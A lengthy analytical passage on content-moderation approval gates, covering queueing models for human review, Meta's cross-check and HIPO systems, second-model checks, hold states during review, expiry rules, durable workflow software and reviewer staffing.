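Numbers from one of the paper's simulations illustrate the admission rule. Text posts have a lifetime of 10,000 steps and are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per step, so r is 0.5. Videos have a lifetime of 1,000 steps, and 95% of them are harmful, so removing them all would be wrong 5% of the time and r is 0.05. With two types, β is about 0.007. Given these values, the software admits another text post if 35 or fewer are waiting, but admits a video only if no other video is waiting.

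Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the average extra loss per time step compared with a benchmark that also has limited reviewers but no queueing delays. They prove that BACID's regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest post lifetime, if the number of post types and the benchmark stay fixed. In the worst case, reviewing nothing or trying to review everything produces regret that grows in proportion to the lifetime itself. If posts stayed relevant four times as long, BACID's bound would roughly double, while the regret of those simpler policies could quadruple. They also show that in some settings no deterministic rule in a broad class can avoid square-root growth.

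In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five other rules did much worse, including one that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers but ignored the actual queue.

In this model, the software immediately removes a post if its type is harmful on average, and a reviewer can only restore it. With an approval gate, such posts stay up while they wait for review. The reasoning about queues still applies to a gate, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

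### Reviews as training data

Reviewers' decisions also provide labels that can improve the classifier. If the classifier's mistakes keep posts from reaching a reviewer, the platform doesn't get review labels that could correct those mistakes. Appeals supply some labels, but only for removed posts whose authors contest the decision.

In a version of Lykouris and Weng's text and video example, the software starts with no data on videos. A standard learning rule queues videos for review because reviewing an unfamiliar type could be very useful. But reviewers always work on the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so in the simulation they never saw a video. The software kept its initial estimate that videos do no harm on average, and left them all up although 95% were harmful.

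The proposed remedy is a separate queue for posts whose labels the classifier needs. This queue holds at most one post at a time, so it can't use up the reviewers' capacity, and they review that post before all others. With this queue, the classifier in the same simulation soon learned that videos were harmful.

Saketos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for language models. In their analysis, a case should go to an expert when the expected harm from the model's error outweighs the burden of the review plus the delay it causes to later cases, so the cut-off depends on the backlog. Their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, because a few lucky answers early on could otherwise lead the system to stop requesting reviews. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, not on moderation. On the medical questions, tracking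 the queue brought no benefit when experts could answer each case before the next arrived, but it became essential when they were slower.

This research builds on older work on learning to defer, which studies when software should hand a decision to a person. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow let a program decline to classify an item for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 1, the penalty for an error is 10 and there is none for waiting, the review band covers probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Later researchers, including Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, trained the classifier and the deferral rule together on a fixed set of labelled cases. Some of this later work allows for human mistakes, but most of it treats reviewers as always available. In 2024, Alves and colleagues added limits on each expert's workload and estimated the experts' errors in advance.

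Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, instead model the queue in detail but assume that reviewers are always right. This is a serious omission for an approval gate, because a rule based on this assumption will send reviewers too many cases. If the longer queue makes them hurry, they will make more mistakes.

### A second model as a check before removal

Having a second model check a proposed removal before the software acts on it can catch mistakes with less human review. The second model can settle some cases by itself and send a person only those where it disagrees with the proposal. In January 2025, Meta announced that it had started using large language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking enforcement action.

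A second model, like a human reviewer, helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier proposes 100 removals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The second model flags 90% of the real violations. It also flags 10% of the mistaken proposals if its errors are independent of the classifier's, or 70% if it resembles the classifier.

| Second model | Both models flag the post | Wrong among these | Models disagree | Real violations among these |
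|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 74 | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Shared errors | 86 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

With independent errors, agreement raises the probability of a violation from 80% to about 97%, so the platform could reasonably remove the 74 posts with agreement without human review and send the other 26 to a reviewer. With shared errors, agreement raises the probability only to 84%. If the platform assumed independence when the errors were shared, it would wrongly remove 14 posts instead of the two or so it expected.

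To check whether the second model would catch the classifier's mistakes, the platform can collect posts that the classifier wrongly flagged and count how many the second model would also remove, with separate counts for each language. This is a better test than the second model's overall accuracy, because most posts are easy and both models get them right. The models' errors are likely to overlap if they learned from the same labels or if both see only the post. For example, both may misread a sarcastic reply if neither can see the message it answers. Giving the second model the rest of the conversation may help more than choosing a larger model.

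Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a cut of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes since January 2025, but it is hard to say how much the second opinions contributed. Social Media Today also reports a 12% fall in automated detection of bullying and harassment, which Meta attributed partly to scaling back automated detection in areas with many false positives. Removing fewer doubtful posts reduces mistakes even without a second model.

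The overlap of errors will matter more as language models take over more reviews from humans at Meta. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), this shift extends to advertisements.

### What Meta's precision figures say about its thresholds

In Meta's latest figures, precision (the share of removals that were correct) is around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Meta first published these figures for the third quarter of 2025. Since that quarter, the share of removals that were wrong has fallen from as much as 13% to about 8% on Instagram and has hardly changed on Facebook. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta says only that its rate of mistakes was steady apart from a brief bug.

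The precision figures are averages over all completed removals, so they don't show whether Meta has set its thresholds well. Suppose half of a platform's removals have a 99% chance of being correct and the other half have an 83% chance, for an average of 91%. If the loss from a wrongful removal is 20 times the cost of a review, and the loss from waiting is the same as before, immediate removal has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of being correct is above about 90%. The platform should then send the whole second half to review, even though its overall average is above that threshold.

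Spam also dominates the total. If 300 million spam removals had 92% precision and eight million removals for violence and incitement had 60%, overall precision would still be about 91%. These precision figures are invented, but the volumes fit the ranges Meta gives for Facebook. When Meta counts wrongful removals, it accounts for this problem by measuring precision for each kind of harm before adding up the errors. But it publishes only the overall percentages in its headline figures, and says they cover "the majority of enforcement actions".

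A platform can also raise its precision by removing less, so the figure should be read alongside prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. The prevalence of adult nudity fell over the same period, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

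### Choosing the reviewer

The thresholds depend on how often the reviewer is wrong, which varies from person to person. With the original costs, a reviewer with a 10% error rate is worth using for scores between 0.22 and 0.73. For a reviewer who barely knows the language and is wrong 30% of the time, that range shrinks to between 0.44 and 0.55, so sending a post to the wrong person can lose almost all the benefit of the gate.

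Language is the obvious first filter, but region often matters too. "Bolillo" means a baton in the Colombian police cartoon but a bread roll in Mexico, so a fluent Spanish speaker from Mexico City might not have understood the joke. A routing rule can use the author's country and the place the post is about, as well as the detected language. Reviewers also need a way to pass a case on, because language detection is unreliable for short posts and for people who mix languages.

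Policy expertise matters most for rules with many exceptions or long lists of groups and symbols. A post usually goes to a specialist team based on which rule the classifier predicts it broke, and that prediction may be wrong. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) corrects for such errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often posts of each true kind receive each label. If 30% of the posts in the hate speech queue are really bullying, the queue's priority should reflect that mixture. Reviewers also need to be able to judge a post under a different rule than the one the classifier predicted.

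Random assignment works well among equally qualified reviewers. Lee and colleagues say it is common practice because it spreads the mental burden evenly. Random assignment also stops anyone from steering a case towards a lenient colleague and makes comparisons of reviewers' error rates fairer.

Reviewers should not answer to people who gain or lose from the decision. An advertising manager who looks after a large customer has a reason to reject removing that customer's post, and a government relations team may prefer to approve removing a post by a minister's critic. The Oversight Board's opinion on Meta's cross-check programme recommended keeping business considerations out of decisions about content of public interest. It also recommended that the team in charge not report to Meta's public policy or government relations staff, or to staff who manage relationships with the affected users.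 The routing software can enforce part of this by withholding a case from anyone responsible for the account.

### When two people should decide

Assigning two reviewers to a case can reduce mistakes, but it uses capacity that other cases need. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a third person decides when two disagree, as can happen in Meta's precision checks. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the average case takes 2.18 reviews instead of one. Ignoring the extra wait, that is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than about 16 reviews. If a mistake counts as 10 units, as above, one reviewer is better.

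Requiring two people to agree before a removal cuts the chance of removing an innocent post from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of missing a violation from 10% to 19%. That would suit a news photograph or the closure of an established business account, where the platform can restrict the account in the meantime, but it would be a poor rule for credible threats.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer can see that the first approved the removal, or if both misunderstand the same slang, the real gain will be smaller. When judging a post requires local knowledge, one reviewer from the relevant region may be more useful than two from elsewhere.

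## Holding the removal while the case waits

After a routing rule sends a proposed removal to a reviewer, the platform must decide what users see during the wait and what happens if no reviewer gets to the case. Meta's cross-check programme, which delays enforcement on selected posts, is the best-documented example. Meta started it in 2013, but the public knew little about it until 2021, when documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, led to press reports and then to the Oversight Board's inquiry.

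### Two routes into cross-check

After software or a reviewer concludes that a post breaks a rule, Meta's cross-check holds the penalty so that someone can look again. A post can qualify for cross-check because of who published it or because of a score.

The first route uses lists of accounts. If Meta flagged a post from a listed account, a person had to review it before the company could act. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, in October 2021. They included politicians, news publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add to the lists. The Oversight Board found that Meta chose accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

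The second route, which Meta introduced in 2021, is open to posts from any account. A program called the cross-check ranker scores each flagged post on five factors: how sensitive or topical the subject is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the decision is to be wrong, how many people the post will probably reach, and how sensitive the account is. Posts with high scores go into a queue for review.

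In 2022, the ranker gave the most weight to the topic and the account. The account score came largely from the lists, so a celebrity's post could rank above an unknown user's post that was more likely to have been flagged by mistake. Cross-check handled several thousand cases a day in 2021, a small share of Meta's daily enforcement. Most of those cases took the ranked route.

About 10% of the ordinary content that Meta's rules cover was not eligible for cross-check, and Meta could act on government removal requests without waiting for it. Some accounts also had automatic exemptions, which Meta calls "technical corrections", from particular rules. Meta gives the example of reputable publishers that post so often that its spam classifier flags them. In 2022, Meta applied about a thousand of these exemptions a day. They are not approval gates, because the software drops the penalty without anyone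 reviewing the post.

### Up to five reviews on the list route

A post from a listed account could go through as many as five reviews before Meta removed it:

1. Software or a reviewer flags the post as a violation.
2. A regional team that knows the language and local context reviews it.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more policy expertise and can make exceptions for newsworthy posts, reviews it. This is the first team that can authorise removal.
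4. In difficult or risky cases, that team reviews the post again with policy specialists and with legal, communications and public policy staff.
5. In rare cases, senior leaders of the company decide.

If any reviewer found that the post broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up. This protects innocent posts very well but lets more violations through. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, an innocent post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming down after the first flag, because four more reviewers would all have to be wrong. But about 34% of violations would stay up after the first flag, because a mistake by any of the four is enough.

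The reviews were not independent. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise, so it relied on translations and notes from the regional team, which had just judged the post a violation.

The ranked route was much shorter. A contractor or a member of the regional team usually made the final decision, and regional teams had to deal with posts from listed accounts first. Most ranked cases never reached the Early Response Team, so their authors had little chance of an exception.

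### Waiting times and overturn rates in 2022

The Board found that posts on both routes stayed fully visible while they waited, and users could still like and share them. Meta's target for the regional team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. On the list route, a final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait Meta reported was 222 days.

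These averages are hard to reconcile. The United States and Canada together supplied 42% of the posts on the list route. If Canadian posts also took about 12 days, the overall average would be about five days even if every other post had taken no time. The true average was probably well above five days, unless the figures cover different periods.

Meta told the Board that it had classed the posts with long waits as low severity. It also said that most views happen when content is fresh, so even a mild violation would have reached most of its audience before a decision.

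The overturn rate on the list route ranged from 30% to 90% across periods. At 30%, seven out of ten held posts broke a rule but stayed up during the wait. The programme was mostly protecting posts that broke no rule when the rate was 90%. On the ranked route, the rate was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May.

Meta wanted high overturn rates, since reviewing only correct decisions would waste the reviewers' time. But the rate also counts mistaken reversals, and the Board saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether the reviewers' final decisions were right.

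### The Neymar case

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. According to The Guardian, the video stayed online for more than a day, and an internal Meta review counted 56 million views before its removal. Meta told the Oversight Board that a backlog had delayed its review of the content.

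The Board found it difficult to understand why a post like this, from an account with more than 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue. Meta removed the content but did not disable Neymar's account, although it told the Board that disabling the account was the normal penalty. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

A wait of about a day was short for the list route, but the video gained roughly two million views an hour. A time limit alone is therefore a poor safeguard when an account has a large audience. A platform could also limit the number of views, for example by automatically hiding a suspected intimate image after its first thousand views if nobody has reviewed it yet. In severe cases, hiding the post from the start would be better still.

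The Board also asked Meta to publish the number of views that held posts received before Meta removed them. Meta declined and pointed to its existing reports on prevalence. Those reports cover everything people view on the platform, so they cannot show how much harm cross-check itself causes.

### Changes since 2022

Meta promised the Oversight Board that it would set response-time targets, plan for surges in volume, and use reviewers who speak the language of a post wherever possible. It also said it would eliminate the backlog on the list route. The Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half, so the waiting times from 2022 are not a reliable guide to cross-check today.

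In April 2024, Meta renamed the list route from Early Response Secondary Review to Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Later that year, it reported a standard process for its human rights and stakeholder teams to nominate accounts for the lists. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users, according to Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025). One result was more investment in a separate system that sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority.

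Some of the Board's main recommendations are still unfinished. In the appendix to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta lists two as long-term work, which are separating accounts it protects for business reasons from those it protects for human rights reasons and requiring more than one employee to approve a new name. Meta has, however, started to recheck every account in the government and civic category, using specialists outside the teams that usually propose those accounts. For the first half of 2026, it also planned to start training reviewers with language expertise to decide policy questions previously left to policy experts.

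### Who bears the cost of the wait

Each hold state divides the cost of a slow review differently.

| Hold state | If the post breaks a rule | If the post is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Left up | Viewers and any victim bear the full harm | Nobody loses anything |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see it, but they get no warning | The author loses readers, perhaps without knowing why |
| Behind a warning | People can avoid it, but a victim gets little relief | Some readers turn away, and the author looks suspect |
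| Hidden with a notice | Viewers and victims are mostly safe during the wait | The author and the readers bear the full cost |

Overturn rates can help a platform choose between leaving posts up and hiding them. Let p be the probability that a held post breaks the rule, H the harm from each hour that a violation stays visible, and L the loss from each hour that an innocent post is hidden. Hiding costs less on average if

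p × H > (1 − p) × L.

If reviewers are usually right, 1 − p, the chance that a post is innocent, is close to the overturn rate. At a rate of 75%, in the middle of the range for the ranked route, p is 0.25, so hiding a post is better only if leaving a violation up for an hour does more than three times as much harm as hiding an innocent post for an hour. At 90%, it would have to do more than nine times as much harm. At 30%, the lowest rate on the list route, hiding is better even if the violation does only half as much harm. When rates were that low, Meta gave many posts more protection than their chance of being innocent could justify.

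Reducing a post's reach often isn't the least damaging option. If harm and loss both rise in proportion to views, halving the reach halves both. The expected damage is then halfway between that of leaving the post up and that of hiding it, so one of those two options is at least as good. Reduced reach makes more sense when the platform has little idea of p, or when harm grows faster than the audience, as it might with a rumour that could set off a riot.

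Putting a warning over content while a case waits can reduce harm more than it reduces legitimate viewing. With graphic war footage, people who would find it upsetting can turn away, and those who want the news can click through. But a warning does not protect someone whose intimate images are behind it, because that person is harmed when anybody sees them.

The length of the wait also matters. Suppose a post gets 90% of its views in its first three days. If the platform leaves it up for five days before removing it, the removal prevents less than a tenth of the views. If the platform hides it for five days and then restores it, an author who broke no rules loses most of the audience. The hold state affects how many people see the post more than the reviewer's decision does.

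The Board advised Meta to hide or remove potentially severe violations while they awaited review, and to use milder measures where the likely harm was lower. It also said that users should see a notice in place of any hidden post, stating that the post was under review. Readers can then see that Meta has not made a final decision, and the author knows why people have stopped seeing the post.

Meta agreed with the recommendation and said it already removed some extremely severe content pending review and reduced the visibility of some other content. This account is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that held posts stayed fully visible. Meta did not name the rules involved or say how many posts it treated this way, so it is unclear whether the Neymar video would have qualified.

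If a platform removes a post before the extra review, the review can only correct a mistaken removal faster, not prevent it. That is reasonable for intimate images, but it would be a bad approach for a category as broad as support for dangerous organisations, where a harmless picture can receive a severe label, as the Colombian cartoon showed.

### What happens when nobody decides

In 2022, the list route had no expiry rule, so a post stayed up until someone made a decision, even if that took 222 days. On the ranked route, a post left the queue after two to four days if no reviewer had reached it. Meta then carried out the original decision, such as a removal, without further review.

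If 1,000 expired cases had been like the ones reviewers reached, 700 to 800 of the removals would have been wrong. The true number was probably lower, because reviewers took posts with higher scores first and the score included the likelihood of a mistake. The posts that expired were therefore more likely to be violations than the ones they reviewed.

It is hard to say how much more likely reviewed cases were to be mistakes than expired ones, because topic and account affected a post's priority more than the chance of a mistake did. A post could expire because its author was obscure or because few reviewers spoke its language, even if the removal was plainly wrong. Every expired post had also scored high enough to enter the queue, so mistakes were probably more common among them than among Meta's removals in general. If expired cases were only half as likely to be mistakes as reviewed ones,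 350 to 400 of the 1,000 removals would still be wrong. A platform can measure the error rate among expired cases by reviewing a random sample of them afterwards.

If a held removal takes effect because the time for review ran out, it combines the drawbacks of leaving posts up and taking them down. Violations stay visible during the days when they get most of their views, and posts that broke no rules still come down without human review. An author who broke no rules keeps the early audience but may get a penalty on the account.

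When a case expires, the platform knows no more about the post than it did at the start. It should therefore choose the action with less expected harm, given the odds that the proposed removal is a mistake. If 70% to 80% of expired removal proposals are mistakes, removal is the better default only if a missed violation is at least two to four times as bad as a wrongful removal. If only 20% are mistakes, removal is usually the better default.

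If posts stay up when their cases expire, a platform's rules will go largely unenforced in any language for which it has too few reviewers. People could also protect a batch of violating posts by flooding the queue with doubtful material until the cases on those posts expire. The Board made a similar point about the list route, where delaying all enforcement for the weeks it took to decide in effect exempted the accounts from the rules.

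The platform can instead escalate an expired case to another team or move it to the front of the queue. This works when expiry is rare. If hundreds of cases expire every hour, the second team will soon have a backlog as well, so an escalated case also needs a time limit and a final default. Some reasonable combinations, which are again judgements, are:

| Proposed removal | Hold state | When time runs out |
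|---|---|---|
| Possible slur that may be a quotation | Left up | Drop the proposal |
| Graphic news photograph from a war | Behind a warning | Drop the proposal, keep the warning |
| Suspected intimate image posted without consent | Hidden with a notice | Escalate, keep it hidden |
| Closure of an established business account | Posting blocked, old posts left up | Escalate, then lift the block if nobody decides |

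Expiry can also make a gate look better staffed than it is, because it shortens the queue without anyone reading the posts. Meta called expiry a key way to avoid a backlog on the ranked route and said it would explore the same approach for the list route when volumes spiked. If a platform calculates its average time to decision only from cases that reviewers reached, the average leaves out the cases that waited longest. The platform should report the share of cases that expire alongside that average.

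The Board suggested that Meta use overturn rates to decide how soon a held case should revert to the first decision. For instance, if reviewers almost never overturned removals under a certain rule, those cases could revert sooner. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base decisions on them, because doing so could create an assumption that a post broke the rules before anyone had reviewed it.

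That objection is weak for the ranked route, where the expiry rule already treated every post that nobody reached as a violation. It is stronger when the rates are broken down by language or region. A low overturn rate might mean that the first decisions in a language are accurate, or that the reviewers don't understand it well enough to notice mistakes. If they are missing mistakes, a shorter limit would send more posts that broke no rules to automatic removal. A platform should have fluent speakers check a sample of decisions before it changes the limit for a language.

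### Correcting mistakes after removal

Meta has a separate system, called High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), for correcting likely mistakes after it has removed a post. According to an Oversight Board (2022) decision, HIPO ranks removed posts by four factors that cross-check also uses: the sensitivity of the topic, the chance of a mistake, the predicted reach and the account. Reviewers then look at as many posts as they have time for.

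Cross-check had once covered the news outlet's page, but the page was no longer on the list after a change to the programme. The post did not go through the ranked route either. Two reviewers wrongly found that it praised a dangerous organisation, and Meta removed it. The post then entered the HIPO queue, where it scored too low to get another review. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on HIPO, and they also handled other queues.

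Cross-check is better than HIPO at protecting posts that break no rules, but on the ranked route this is true only if a reviewer reaches the post in time. If no reviewer does, HIPO leaves the post down. The ranked route took such posts down after a few days.

HIPO works better when the removal was correct, because the post does no further harm while the case waits. One HIPO review can also correct several mistakes, because Meta's software restores a removed post if it matches content that reviewers have found not to break the rules. If that had happened with the Colombian police cartoon, a single successful appeal could have restored the other copies.

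### Pausing and resuming a removal in software

An approval gate may have to hold a removal for hours or days, while servers restart and engineers update the code. If the program paused before the removal and waited for the reviewer, a restart would lose the case. The software therefore has to save the proposed removal in a database, with the post, the exact version of its text or image, the rule, the requested penalty, the hold state and the expiry time. The program can then stop running. When the reviewer decides or the time runs out, another process loads the saved case and continues.

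Existing frameworks provide much of this. Temporal, an open-source system for running long processes, records each step and uses that record to resume a process where it stopped after a crash. A process can also wait for a reviewer's decision or a 24-hour timer, and continue with whichever comes first.

LangGraph, an open-source framework for building AI agents, has a function called "interrupt" that saves the agent's state and pauses until a person answers. The pause survives a restart only if the developer saves the state in durable storage, such as a database. When the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the start, so a step that tells the author their post is under review and then asks for approval will send the notice twice. Developers can avoid this by putting the notice in a separate, earlier step.

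The removal itself should take effect exactly once, but network failures make this hard to guarantee. Suppose the platform removes a post on the software's command, but the network fails before the confirmation comes back. The software can't determine whether the removal happened. If it never resends the command after such failures, some approved removals won't take place. But resending it may cause the platform to record a second violation against the author, or to take down a post that an appeal has since restored.

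After a failure, Temporal can repeat a step that affects an outside system, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself. The usual solution is to give each approved removal a unique number. The service that removes posts stores the number with the result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result without doing anything else. The account penalty has to use the same number, or a repeated command might leave the post unchanged but add a second strike.

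A reviewer's decision can also arrive just as the case expires. If a reviewer rejects a removal one second before the time limit, a slow server might process the expiry first and remove the post anyway. To prevent this, the database should let a case change only once, from "pending" to "approved", "rejected" or "expired". Reviewers also need to see if a case expires while they are reading it. It is better to pause the time limit for a few minutes when a reviewer opens a case.

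Before carrying out an approved removal, the software should check that the approval still applies. In the bus example, suppose the author replaces the slur with asterisks at 11:01, while the reviewer is looking at the original text. If the reviewer approves the removal at 11:02, the approval is for a version of the post that no longer exists. The software can detect this by comparing the current post with the saved version. The comparison should include anything else the decision depended on, such as a picture's caption or the message a comment replies to.

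The platform may also have changed the rule. After a wait of several months, like the longest ones in cross-check, a post that broke the old rule could be allowed under the new one. The saved case should therefore include the version of the rule that the reviewer applied. The case needs a new decision if the rule has changed in a relevant way or if another team has since restored the post on appeal.

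Under a strict check like this, someone who posts a threat could avoid removal by changing a comma every few minutes, because each edit would cancel the latest approval. In severe cases, the platform can block edits during the review, or keep the post hidden and send each new version to the front of the same reviewer's queue. In milder cases, the software can ignore changes to punctuation and spacing, but it should not ignore every small edit, because adding the word "not" can reverse a post's meaning.

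## Reviewer capacity and waiting time

How long a proposed removal waits depends mainly on how much spare capacity the reviewers have. A team that is busy almost all the time can keep up on an ordinary day but need several days to clear a few hours of extra work.

### Why waits grow near full capacity

Suppose that 16 reviewers each decide 60 cases an hour, for a total of 960. If 950 cases arrive each hour, the reviewers are busy 99% of the time. Cases wait because they arrive in clusters, some take longer to read than others, and reviewers can't save idle minutes for a later cluster. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly a minute, almost none would wait. With room for only ten extra cases an hour, the team needs two hours to clear a cluster of 20. Eighteen reviewers would have room for 130 extra cases an hour and would clear the same cluster in about nine minutes.

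The table gives the average wait when 950 cases arrive each hour, calculated with the Erlang C formula. This formula is a standard tool for planning call centres and assumes that arrivals and reading times vary at random around a steady average.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 5.7 minutes |
| 17 | 93% | 36 seconds |
| 18 | 88% | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 79% | 3 seconds |

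Now suppose a riot raises arrivals to 1,140 cases an hour for four hours. The 16 reviewers fall behind by 180 cases an hour, so 720 extra cases are waiting when the surge ends. One reviewer could decide those in 12 hours, but the team has time for only ten of them an hour on top of new arrivals, so the backlog takes 72 hours to clear. With 18 reviewers, the same surge leaves 240 extra cases, which they clear in under two hours.

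If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is about 45 minutes with 16 reviewers and 13 minutes with 18. Total waiting time across all cases differs much more, at roughly 27,000 hours with 16 reviewers and 700 with 18, because the smaller team's backlog lasts for days. If the surge came every day, the 16 reviewers would never catch up. Three more people on call during the four-hour surge would prevent the backlog.

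Facebook has used a simulator to predict the effects of changes to human review before managers make them. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the program, which replays past cases with the reviewers' recorded schedules and skills. A live experiment would be hard to interpret because reviewers work on several queues, and a change to one affects the others.

In one small example, managers consider moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. The move increases the Texas team's work by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available. This raises the average time to decision about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). The hours are based on past data, and the decision times are simulated.

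Available hours are also hard to measure. The Facebook team suggests treating a lack of mouse or keyboard activity as a rough sign that a reviewer is not working, but a reviewer watching a long video may not use either. If the estimate of working time is a few per cent too high, a team that seems to have spare capacity may have none.

### Which case goes first

When cases have to wait, their order determines who bears the delay. First come, first served is easy to explain and gives every case a turn, but it can leave a threat waiting behind a hundred insults. Ranking by severity fixes that, but reviewers with an overloaded queue may never reach the milder cases. Ranking by expected views prioritizes the posts that the most people are expected to see.

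None of these rules accounts for how long a review takes. Suppose a short text does 3 units of harm for every minute it waits and takes one minute to review, while a video does 12 units and takes ten minutes. If the reviewer starts with the video, the text does 30 units of harm during its ten-minute wait, compared with 12 units from the video's one-minute wait if she starts with the text. In general, the reviewer should divide each item's harm per minute by its review time in minutes and start with the highest result, here 3 for the text and 1.2 for the video. Queueing researchers call this the cμ rule, where c is the harm per minute of waiting and μ is the number of reviews that can be completed per minute.

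The right review order also depends on whether posts stay up or are hidden while they wait. If posts stay up, a case's priority should rise with the probability that the post breaks a rule and with the views it will get. If posts are hidden, priority should rise with the probability that the post doesn't break a rule. Of two hidden posts with the same expected audience, reviewers should check the one that is 60% likely to break a rule before the one that is 90% likely to.

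A platform can also raise a case's priority the longer it waits. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that adds the probability that a case will need escalation to a term that grows while the case waits. Giving the second term more weight meant fewer cases missed their time limit, but urgent cases waited longer.

They also compared two ways of sharing reviewers among 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C. Strict ranking always served group A first, then B, then C. The split gave A and C together 60% of the work and B 40%. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, and the split did better when there were more. This is weak evidence about strict ranking in general, because most of the valuable cases were in A and C, and the ranking tested put B ahead of C.

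### Views that come early and are hard to predict

The cμ rule is known to work best when each hour of waiting does the same amount of harm. A generalised version, which uses the current rate of harm, also works well in busy queues when the harm per hour rises. For most posts, the harm per hour falls. Suppose a post gets 1,000 views in its first hour and half as many in each hour after that, for a total of about 2,000. After four hours, a reviewer can prevent only about 125 of those views. Reviewing the oldest case first then means working on posts that most of their audience has already seen, while new ones collect views.

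Other standard assumptions also fail. Makhijani and colleagues point out that arrivals and staffing at Facebook change over time, that there are sometimes too few reviewers, and that nobody knows a post's future views or true severity when it joins the queue.

Gocmen and colleagues' scheduling method, first published in 2025, deals with the uncertainty about views. In their example, one text and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can review only one post per period. A text causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video causes 3 units in its first period, then either 0 or 6 units in each of the next four, with equal probability.

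A new video does more harm than a text, both immediately and on average over its life (15 units against 10), so under the usual rules the reviewer always chooses the video. The reviewer never reaches the texts, which do 10 units of harm per period. The reviewer can instead leave each video for one period and review it only if it becomes popular. This allows 3 units of harm per video, but half the videos then need no review, and the reviewer can use the time saved to review half the texts. Total harm falls to 8 units per period.

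For practical use, the authors simplify the method to a single formula. A post's priority is

p × (v + the predicted value of min(γ, R)),

where p is the probability that it breaks a rule, v is its views in the last period, R is its remaining views and γ is a cap. The cap reflects the option of reviewing a post later if it goes viral. Take a post with a 1% chance of ten million more views and a 99% chance of 1,000. It has about 101,000 expected views, far more than a post that is certain to get 5,000. With a cap of 50,000, its figure drops to 1,490, and the second post goes first if p and v are the same for both.

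Gocmen and colleagues tested the formula on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, using half to train the prediction and half to test it. They varied the number of reviewers so that between 1% and 20% of the queue could be reviewed. The new formula led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating posts than two existing approaches. Both of those rank posts by views multiplied by the probability of a violation. One, which Meta has used, counts the latest views, and the other counts predicted remaining views. The new formula needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match either approach's result.

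The view counts were real, but the researchers assigned the violation probabilities at random. Videos that break the rules may spread differently from ordinary ones, and a gate that holds posts for hours needs hourly rather than daily predictions. The gain was also smaller in a simulation of online advertisements. The formula did much better when given the actual future views, so improving the forecasts could help more than refining the ranking.

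The method counts only views of violating posts, so at a gate it ignores the harm to innocent authors whose posts are hidden during the wait. The test did not measure this harm. The method suits queues where reviewers will never see most cases, but the 16 reviewers in the example eventually reach every case, so a better order can only affect which ones wait longest.

### When software mislabels the cases

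Priority rules usually depend on a classifier's label, which may be wrong. Suppose a threat does 20 units of harm per hour and takes four minutes to review, while an insult does 8 and takes two. Dividing the hourly harm by the review time gives threats a priority of 5 and insults a priority of 4, so threats should go first. But if 40% of the posts labelled as threats are harmless jokes that take just as long to review, the average harm in that queue is only 12 units per hour, and its priority falls to 3. If the insult labels are reliable, insults should then go first.

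Lee and colleagues tested their confusion-matrix correction, which adjusts priorities for classification errors, on real comments from news sites. They sorted the comments into ten types by whether each was toxic and which of five groups it mentioned. In their simulation, toxic comments carried a higher penalty for delay and took longer to review. The corrected rule closed about 30% of the gap in delay penalties between the uncorrected rule and a rule that knew every comment's true type. It also beat the best of 672 versions of a system that learned its schedule by trial and error.

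A more accurate classifier does not always make a better review queue. One of the team's models was right 88% of the time on average but only 55% on its worst type of comment, while another scored 84% and 68%. Which model works better depends on which comments each one mislabels, since mislabelling a comment that is harmful and slow to review causes more delay and harm than mislabelling a mild one. The team also offers a way to compare classifiers by the queueing cost they produce and choose staffing levels at the same time.

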